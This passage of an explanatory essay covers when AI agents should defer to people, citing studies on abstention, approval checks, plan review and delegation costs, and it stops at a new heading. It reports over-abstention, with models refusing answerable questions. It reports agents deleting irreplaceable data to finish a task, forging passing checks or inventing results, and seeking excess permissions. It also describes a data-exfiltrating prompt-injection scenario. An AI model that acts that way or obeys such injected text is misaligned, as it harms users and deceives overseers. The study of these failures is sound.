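*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it usually helps. Giving the models more room to reason made their answers more accurate but did not make them abstain more, and sometimes made them abstain less. An instruction describing when to abstain helped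 both kinds of model.

How well a model notices that a case is unfamiliar seems to depend on how it was trained. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked models about news from 2023, which was in their training data, and from late 2025, which was not. Models that had learned by imitating written reasoning refused 73.6% of the 2023 questions and 77.4% of the 2025 ones, so they were refusing almost regardless of what they knew. Models trained by reinforcement learning refused too few of the 2025 questions.

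Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on abstention, while *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tend to abstain better. The two studies used different models and questions, so both could be right. Neither covers the leading models of 2026.

A model that abstains more often can also refuse questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents and were trained specifically to abstain. In the smaller of the two models, correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered from the documents or its own knowledge. Without the abstention training, the same model had answered 43.2% of those declined questions correctly. Each of these refusals counts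 as a loss of *a* in the deferral rule, and an agent that refuses too often returns the work to the person.

### Learning where people do better

The deferral rule assumes that the person is always right. If the person is right with probability q, asking costs a plus the expected loss from the person's own mistakes, so the agent should ask when:

(q − p) × L > a

If the agent has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.70), asking a bookkeeper who is right 90% of the time costs £5 and reduces the expected loss from errors by £20. Asking a trainee who is right 72% of the time reduces that loss by only £2, less than the £5 cost, so the agent should not ask the trainee.

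Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison for each case. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described the approach in 2018. Developers collect past cases with the correct answer, the system's answer and a person's answer. They train the system to either answer a case or pass it to the person, with a penalty whenever the answer given is wrong, whether it came from the system or the person. With enough accounts like the ten that the agent, bookkeeper and trainee judged earlier, the system could learn to keep the kind that the agent gets right and pass on the kind that only the bookkeeper gets right.

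Such a system can learn only from cases that people have already answered. If none of those were credit notes from the packaging supplier, it has to judge these records by what they look like. They look like bills, so it would probably keep them. The company would also need new data if the bookkeeper left, because the system would have learned her strengths and not her successor's.

### A guarantee that depends on familiar cases

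Conformal prediction offers a guaranteed limit on errors without requiring well-calibrated confidence. Suppose the agent must label each record as a bill, a credit note or a duplicate, and gives each label a probability. The company takes 99 past records whose correct labels it knows. For each one, it calculates a score:

score = 1 − the probability the agent gave to the correct label

It then sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.60, as a cut-off. For a new record, the agent keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.40, since those labels score 0.60 or less. If it gives "bill" 0.55 and "credit note" 0.42, it keeps both and asks a person. If it gives "bill" 0.97, it keeps only that label and acts.

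The method keeps the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new record comes from the same source as the old ones. The new record's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below the cut-off. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner called KnowNo that works this way. It lists what the user might have meant and asks for help if more than one possibility remains.

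This argument fails if the new records differ from the old ones. Suppose the 99 records contained no credits from the packaging supplier, and the agent gives "bill" 0.97 for each such credit. "Credit note" then gets at most 0.03, so the agent drops the correct label without asking and is wrong every time. The guarantee weakens on unfamiliar cases, where the company most needs it.

Rare cases are a problem even when nothing has changed. The guarantee applies to the average over all records, and the 30 credit notes make up only 0.15% of the 20,000. An agent with a 99% guarantee could get all 30 wrong and still meet that guarantee.

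### Asking only when help would matter

Kiyani and colleagues start from the observation that an agent can be unsure of an answer that nobody could improve. They therefore try to predict whether help would change the result for the better. The error they control is the share of useful help that the agent fails to request:

missed-support error = cases where help would have improved the result but the agent did not ask ÷ all cases where help would have improved it

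The aim is to ask for help as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a chosen target. The provably best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold.

In practice nobody knows this probability, so their software estimates it with a score and adjusts the threshold as it runs. The agent always asks for help when the score is above the threshold. When the score is below, it still asks in a small random share of cases, often 10%, to find any where help would be useful. If help proves useful in one of these random checks, the threshold drops and the agent asks more often. If help proves useful in a case above the threshold, the threshold rises slightly.

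The researchers tested three models on four kinds of task and let them ask for help: further patient details in medical diagnosis, database queries for questions about data tables, the locations of objects in household planning, and hints from a stronger model in competition mathematics. The table shows, in percent, what Gemini-2.5-Flash did when it decided for itself when to ask. The last column shows what it would have missed if it had asked equally often but at random.

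| Task | Score alone | Score with help | Help improved the result | Asked for help | Useful help missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 49.8 | 76.5 | 34.1 | 47.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Data tables | 63.4 | 76.5 | 19.0 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 54.3 |
| Household plans | 13.6 | 20.0 | 51.4 | 63.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Mathematics | 90.8 | 92.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 34.6 |

In diagnosis, where help made a large difference, the model was no better than chance at choosing when to ask for it. In mathematics, it asked for help on nearly two-thirds of the problems, although help improved only 4.2% of the results.

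The researchers then set their software to miss the same share of useful help as each model missed on its own, and compared how often each asked for help. Scores learned from the text of each task led to fewer requests in all 12 combinations of model and task. Learned scores that also used the model's own confidence led to fewer in 11. Confidence without any learning was unreliable, and sometimes led to far more requests than the model would have made by itself. Because the software was set to match each model's own rate of missed help, these results show fewer requests but no reduction in missed help. For Gemini's diagnoses, the software was still allowed to miss more than half of the useful help.

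Unlike standard conformal prediction, this method does not assume that new cases resemble old ones. It does assume that each request for help reveals whether the help was useful, which is easy to tell with a database and harder with a manager's opinion. The formal guarantee also takes effect slowly. With settings typical of the experiments (10% random checks and a step size of 0.05) and 95% certainty, it allows the error to exceed its target by up to 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases where help would have mattered, and by about six points after 100,000. The measured error settled near its target much sooner than the proof guarantees.

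For the invoices, the random checks might be the most valuable part. If 10% of the records were checked, the bookkeeper would have about 2,000 questions to answer, which would take nearly three hours at five seconds each. The sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30 credit notes. She knows what the C means, so one would be enough, provided she was still paying attention when it came up.

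### Handing over a move in a maze

Some newer models do choose well when the person's advantage is obvious. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent and a person each controlled one figure in the same small maze. Only one figure could move per turn, and the team finished when either reached the exit. The agent saw the whole map, while the person saw only the nearby part. On each turn, the agent could move its own figure, tell the person which way to go, or hand over the move without advice.

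The researchers varied who started closer to the exit. Four of them played the human part in a total of 480 games. The table shows how often each model finished a maze alone within ten moves, and how often it gave the person the first move in the shared games.

| Model | Finished alone (%) | Person moves first: agent closer (%) | Person moves first: equal distance (%) | Person moves first: person closer (%) |
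|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Command A+ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| Command R | 22 | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |

The three models that could solve the maze alone gave the person the first move mainly when doing so saved time. Command R involved the person more often when the distances were equal than when the person was closer and so had an advantage. A company that counted only how often its agent asked for help would miss this difference.

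No model let the person move first without also saying which way to go. That was reasonable in the maze, because the agent could see more than the person. In the case of the packaging supplier, the bookkeeper knows something the agent does not, and the agent cannot work out her advantage from a map. The experiment shows that capable models can use a person's strengths when they can calculate them. It did not test whether the models recognise that a person may know something they have never seen.

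### Noticing from the finished work

If the agent does not notice that a case is unfamiliar, the person who reads its work might. But a report can look the same whether or not the agent understood the case. For example, the table with three zeros for the log files was neat and complete.

None of these studies asked people to pick out unfamiliar cases from an agent's finished work, so the evidence is indirect, but it is not encouraging. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, when the model had got a question wrong, people usually adopted the incorrect suggestion. In the dark-mode task, a plausible patch made the estimating agent more confident, and a busy human reviewer could easily react the same way.

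The final answer may also leave out doubts that the model wrote down while reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then answered definitively. People who read the reasoning would see more of these doubts, but they would also get more false alarms, because the models express doubt about questions they can answer too.

People are best at noticing that a case is unfamiliar when they know something that the output contradicts. For example, someone who knew the system had crashed that week would question a log with no errors.

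### Signals from outside the model

The harness can detect some signs of trouble without relying on the agent's self-assessment or a reader's alertness. Four are easy to record: a changed version or format, a failed check, disagreement between repeated runs, and repeated retries. These signs would have been much more useful for the log files than for the packaging supplier.

| Signal | Log files in UTF-16 | Packaging supplier's credit notes |
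|---|---|---|
| Changed version or format | Yes, if the harness records how each file stores text | No, because the whole migration is a change and nothing singles out this supplier |
| Failed check | Yes, if a check compares the counts with those of earlier weeks | Only if a check uses the bank statements |
| Disagreement between runs | Yes, if one run finds the true counts and another reports zeros | Unlikely, because every run would probably copy the amounts |
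| Repeated retries | Yes, because the failed run repeated the same kind of search | No, because the import works first time |

A version change is the easiest of these to detect, but most updates are harmless. To narrow the search, *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) suggests that the company run the same tasks before and after a change and list those that only the old setup completed. For each one, the company then finds the first checkpoint affected and records what should have been there and what was. It also treats any explanation as a guess until someone has tested it, since an agent that stopped when its usage allowance ran out did not necessarily reason badly.

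Failed checks are valuable because they can draw on evidence that the agent never used. In the table, only the comparison with bank statements catches the credit notes. But someone has to think of that check first, so the job of noticing unfamiliar cases moves to whoever designs the checks.

Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistakes on the spacecraft cases in every repeat. Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In 87% of cases, Kaddour's three models agreed before the programming tasks began on whether the work would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Mohammad and Hasan (2026) point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model can also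 pass a consistency test by not committing to an answer. One small model in their study almost never contradicted itself, but it gave a definite answer to only 7.4% of the questions.

Repeated retries can show that an agent is stuck, as when Claude Opus 5.5 kept pulling the same blocked bolt in the simulated kitchens. Hathidara found that the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, without using the agent's confidence. On the chores and text adventures, they predicted failure better than the specially trained model's confidence did. But a long run can be noticed only after the agent has spent the effort and perhaps done some damage. In the first few steps, the step count is almost useless for predicting failure.

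Software can combine many such signals. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple model on features of an agent's whole run, including how its confidence rose and fell. On eight sets of tasks, this model predicted the agent's success better than the alternatives they tried. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, instead used the numbers inside the agent's model as it worked, which predicted success better than its visible output did. They tested three small open models, however, and a company that rents a closed model usually cannot see those numbers.

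Once a company has records of these signals, it can use them in the deferral rule in place of the agent's reported confidence. Suppose past runs with at least three retries were wrong 20% of the time. The expected loss from leaving such a run alone is £20, so a £5 question is worthwhile. If runs after a routine software update were wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss is £2 and the agent should carry on. The rule would still miss the credit notes, because they set off none of the automatic signals. The company can catch these only by comparing the records with an outside source, or by asking the bookkeeper before the work starts whether she treats any supplier differently.

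## What should people check: actions, plans or results?

A person can check an agent's work when it asks to take an action, when it proposes a plan or when it delivers a result. On a long job, nobody has time to do all three thoroughly. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve its actions one at a time, but recent evidence suggests this is a poor use of their attention.

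### One dangerous command per session

Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company made the change. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each tool call in the user's place. It allows ordinary actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

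To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

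Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the check's decisions on the same commands. This table follows from the counts it published:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check alone.

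Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other requests. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue probably explains some of the fall, but it can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

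Anthropic sells the product and ran the study to support a decision about it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by clicking through. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, so the check lets most work through. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

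The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the trial's findings, but the comparison was not randomised, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

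The trial also tested only clearly dangerous commands, not harmless-looking ones that rest on a false assumption, such as copying the packaging supplier's credit notes as bills.

### What the automated check can miss

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post responding to Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation.

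Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. For example, an attacker could write a software package's instructions so that, before running the tests, the agent fetches some files with a helper program that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The command would look like ordinary preparation, and he doubts any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

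Outside groups have done some testing, though Anthropic commissioned or took part in it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off, so this result gives little evidence of how much the check helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted attacks in recorded coding sessions. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

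People can't always tell from a command's wording what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it might remove only old build files in one project but the source code and its history in another. Their system runs each command in a sealed environment and judges its effects before making them permanent. In their tests, judging the effects allowed less harm than judging the command's text.

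The user's request can also be unclear. In an independent test cited by Wu and colleagues, Ji and colleagues found that Anthropic's check missed far more on tasks with an ambiguous target or scope.

The check can catch some misinterpreted requests. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The check blocked the assignment because the role clearly exceeded the request.

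### Why rejecting a plan is not the same as catching an error

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. So people at least seem to engage with plans, which is a reason to direct human attention to them.

But the figures do not show that people catch thirteen times as many errors in plans. Users may reject a sound plan because they remember a requirement they left out, prefer another design or decide the job is too large. A plan also contains many decisions, so users have more to object to than in a single command.

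The figures are also hard to interpret unless we know how many plans were bad. Suppose 20 plans out of 100 contain a serious error, and users reject 39. Users who choose at random will stop about eight of the bad plans, while users who recognise every error will stop all 20 and reject 19 more for other reasons. For actions, a 3% rejection rate might even be too high if fewer than 3% of the requests are harmful.

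*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. The analysis covered 248 people recruited online, who each worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent started with a flawed plan in three tasks and a correct plan in the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, and about half could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out. Some could do both and some neither.

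In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it would skip one of the transactions. A tutorial had explained this limit to the participants.

Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and group, and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one. Their trust was therefore almost useless for telling flawed plans from correct ones. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

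Editing did not reliably help either. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. Ranges in the table span the averages of the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Original plan | After people could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
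| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Editing improved the currency plan but made the television repair plan and all three correct plans worse. The correct plans already had the highest possible score, so edits could not improve them. Still, an approval process that lets people edit plans can make good ones worse. Participants who could edit also found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident in the plans.

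Checking individual actions did help with the trip. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions when carrying it out. No more than 6% of attempts succeeded without human involvement in that stage, compared with 22% to 23% when people could correct the actions. Participants were judging choices they could understand, such as which itinerary to book, and this is much easier than assessing a line of code.

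The experiment used a model that is very old by 2026 standards, and some of the flaws came from the format of its plans. Participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of a few pence. Most importantly, they had no special knowledge, and everything they needed was in the task description, so they were essentially proofreading.

The bookkeeper, by contrast, knows something that is missing from the plan. Her review may therefore be most useful for collecting such facts through an open question, rather than for approving a list of steps. No study described here has compared these two ways of reviewing a plan.

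### Where a long run went wrong

A good plan does not guarantee a good result. In a study by He and colleagues, the agent got 235 of the 717 cases with a top-scoring plan wrong. Newer agents carry out plans far better, but someone still has to check what they produce.

The source of an error in a long run is hard to find. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 recorded runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. The researchers then asked six leading models to find that mistake in a selection of the runs.

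The best score for identifying the exact step was 26.8% on failed software runs and 32.3% on failed command-line runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best scores to 48.7% and 54.2%. The models did better on data analysis, where the best score was 63.2%, but those runs averaged only ten steps.

The models found it easier to tell whether a run had failed at all, but they still made many mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs, but its other reported figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the successful ones, so someone would have to recheck a lot of good work. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the failures.

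Checking only the final step would not have been enough either, because it looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs. The first mistake usually came earlier, and in 46% of the runs that went wrong, it was a mistake in reasoning or planning. Models categorized the mistakes, so the 46% is approximate, but it is another reason to pay attention to framing.

An agent can produce a correct result and still do damage that the result doesn't show. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space. It deleted the largest folder it could find, finished the job and passed the final test. The folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. Across all the runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In 97% of the 65, the agent acknowledged no risk. Such actions were rare, but a review of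 the result comes too late to prevent irreversible damage.

Other agents invented results or forged a passing check, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may be relying on a false account. The reviewer needs independent evidence, such as a test the agent cannot alter or, for the invoices, the bank statements.

Rahman and colleagues found some support for this. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the mistake by reasoning in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, apparently because failed tests exposed the errors. In command-line work, agents usually noticed their mistakes but recovered and solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of feedback from the environment. But they call the comparison directional because it rests on smaller samples, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

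Their preprint is unfinished, and some of its analyses are still placeholders. The reviewers in its tests were also models, so the results don't show how well people would do. A bookkeeper might recognise a wrong balance faster than a model, but she could hardly read hundreds of technical steps for every job.

Specialised checking software may eventually help. The researchers trained a small model, Scout, on the annotated runs, and it located first mistakes better than the larger models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. Choosing among attempts helps only if at least one of them is right.

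### How experienced users supervise an agent

People who use agents regularly tend to approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, which predates the new default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

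That may be too generous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption. The study does not show whether people stepped in at the right moments, and experienced users may have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder work.

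Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more often than people interrupted it and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. Still, when users and Claude Code talk during a job, much of the conversation seems to be about how to approach the task and what information is missing.

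Anthropic uses this evidence to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but the trial with 1,053 testers is a good argument for its position. Any legal duty to oversee an agent would also have to be one people can carry out.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

If people cannot usefully approve every action, one simple option is for them to review only those that cannot be undone. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls on its public interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job with 1,000 tool calls would need about eight human decisions.

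That estimate is uncertain. Claude classified each call without seeing the whole job, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test and reverse changes. The share could be much higher in work with payments or patients.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a folder is reversible if a recent backup exists. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public site may reveal secrets that nobody can take back. Anthropic's check therefore covers where the code is going and, before the agent discards changes, whether any work is unsaved. Simple rules based on wording would miss many unsafe actions. When Rahman and colleagues searched their runs for suspicious text patterns, the search missed 77% of them.

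Companies that use auto mode already sort actions roughly this way, according to customer interviews in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the agent to delete whole folders. At Garner Health, a manager set the automated check not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, so they show that the approach is practical but not that it prevents harm.

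For the invoice migration, the company might sort the main actions like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a test copy of the new system | Yes, by deleting the copy | Automated check only |
| Delete the old records | Only if a complete backup exists | The agent has no permission to do it |
| Email a supplier about a balance | No | The bookkeeper approves the message |
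| Turn on automatic payments | Not fully, because money may be hard to recover | The bookkeeper decides after the result review |

Removing an agent's permission to do something is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. It estimated that only about 17% matched a control built into the software, and describes even that figure as too high. The permission settings do not inspect what a file contains, so they cannot enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", though the agent may still follow it.

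### Dividing the checks in the invoice migration

The company could first use the bookkeeper's time to help frame the task. The agent would inspect both systems without changing them, then list its assumptions and ask her an open question about unusual suppliers. Singh and colleagues' results are good evidence that agents do better when they receive the missing fact, but we are inferring that this kind of interview would bring it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* gives a reason not to simply show her a plausible plan.

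The agent would then do the migration in a test copy, without permission to delete the old records or pay anyone. An automated check would block dangerous commands, and the bookkeeper wouldn't have to approve routine ones. This is the best-tested part of the design, although the vendor ran the main trial itself. The limits on the agent's permissions don't depend on the check, since an agent without access to the payment system cannot send money through it.

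Next, someone would compare the new balances with the payments on the bank statements. The agent could write the program that makes the comparison, but a person should choose the evidence and confirm that the program uses it. Otherwise the agent could repeat its mistaken assumption in the test. Tests seem to help agents recover in software work, but applying this to accounts is again an inference.

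The bookkeeper would only then decide whether to turn on automatic payments. Nobody has tested whether people consider requests carefully when an agent asks them about only a handful of irreversible steps. The testers' results suggest that fewer requests would help but not be enough, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. People who rarely have to intervene may also lose the skill and attention they need to do so.

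The request should therefore describe the consequence in terms she can judge. She might not understand the command that enables a payment schedule, but she would be much more likely to understand a message that the packaging supplier will receive £1,200 tomorrow, next to a bank record showing that it normally receives £800.

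## When does delegation pay once checking is counted?

Delegating a task to an agent usually saves less time than the agent's speed suggests, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. Estimates of the saving often leave out the checking. In an Anthropic research note on 100,000 real conversations, Claude estimated that people's tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI and that using it saved 80% of the time, or about 67 minutes on a task of that length. Anthropic acknowledges that this omits time people spent outside the conversation, including checking Claude's work. Half an hour of checking would cut the 67-minute saving to 37 minutes.

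### The cost of delegating one task

Suppose the company with the new accounting system wants to reconcile its supplier accounts each month, which means comparing what each supplier billed with what the company paid. One account takes the bookkeeper an hour by hand. If she gives it to the agent, the expected cost in minutes is:

b + c + (1 − p) × [d × h + (1 − d) × L]

She spends b minutes briefing the agent and c minutes checking its work. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, her check catches the failure with probability d, and she then does the account by hand in h minutes. If the check misses the failure, the company loses the equivalent of L minutes to the error. Delegating is worthwhile when the expected total is less than h. The deferral rule is a similar comparison for a single question from the agent, but it leaves out briefing and checking.

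Let the briefing take 5 minutes and the check 10, and let the check catch 80% of failures. Suppose a missed error takes 300 minutes to put right. For a familiar account, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, the cost is:

5 + 10 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300) = 20.4

The agent gets an unfamiliar account right half the time, so delegating one takes 69 minutes on average, and the bookkeeper would do better to spend the hour doing it herself. If a missed error took 3,000 minutes to fix, perhaps because the company overpaid a supplier and struggled to recover the money, the average would be 47.4 minutes for the familiar account and 339 for the unfamiliar one.

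These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real accounts department. In this example, higher stakes raise the success rate the agent needs to break even from 58% to 93%, although the agent is equally accurate in both cases.

The company also has to recognise which accounts are unfamiliar. If a fifth of them are, the average cost per account is:

| Who does the accounts | Missed error costs 300 minutes | Missed error costs 3,000 minutes |
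|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper does all of them | 60 | 60 |
| Agent does all of them | 30 | 106 |
| Agent does the familiar ones, bookkeeper the rest | 28 | 50 |

Sorting the accounts saves less than two minutes per account when errors do little harm. If errors do serious harm, delegating every account is far worse than not using the agent at all, and the company gains from the agent only if it sorts the accounts well.

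The last row assumes that the company sorts familiar accounts from unfamiliar ones perfectly. At the higher stakes, it would have to identify about 82% of the unfamiliar accounts just to break even with doing everything by hand, even if it never sent the bookkeeper a familiar one by mistake. Sending her a familiar account wastes about 13 minutes, while giving the agent an unfamiliar one adds 279, so the company should send her any account with more than about a 4% chance of being unfamiliar.

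People already do some of this sorting. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it. Delegating those tasks could save the most time because they take so long by hand, but a lower success rate can cancel that advantage.

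The model also shows when the check itself is worthwhile. A check takes c minutes and saves, on average:

(1 − p) × d × (L − h)

For familiar accounts where errors are quick to fix, checking saves 9.6 minutes, slightly less than the 10 minutes it takes, so the bookkeeper could reasonably skip it. If errors are slow to fix, the same check saves almost two hours.

The model is biased against the agent because it assumes that the bookkeeper never makes a mistake. If she made a serious error on one account in a hundred, doing an account by hand would take an average of 90 minutes once those errors are counted. But using the same d for familiar and unfamiliar accounts may bias the model in the agent's favor. On unfamiliar accounts, d could be close to zero if the reviewer shares the agent's false assumption. Even when the danger is obvious, a d of 80% may be too high, since the testers in Anthropic's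 trial refused fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Most of the evidence about the time and effort delegation really takes comes from software development. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial that timed whole tasks, including briefing and checking. The abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 developers doing 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI tools were allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

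Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had greatly overestimated how much AI would speed them up, so a team that relies on its own impressions could fail to notice that delegation is slowing it down.

That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR (2026) published early results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

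METR does not trust these figures, mainly because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Participants who ran agents struggled to report how long a task took because they often worked on something else while waiting. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than these estimates suggest, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

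The second trial offers a hint that developers can recognise good tasks to delegate. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before the random draw, so they could not have based them on how the task went. However, the reanalysis uses the same incomplete sample, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

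Both trials measured how long developers took to finish a task. The results would not include a mistake discovered months later, although it belongs in L.

### Twice the work for each reviewer

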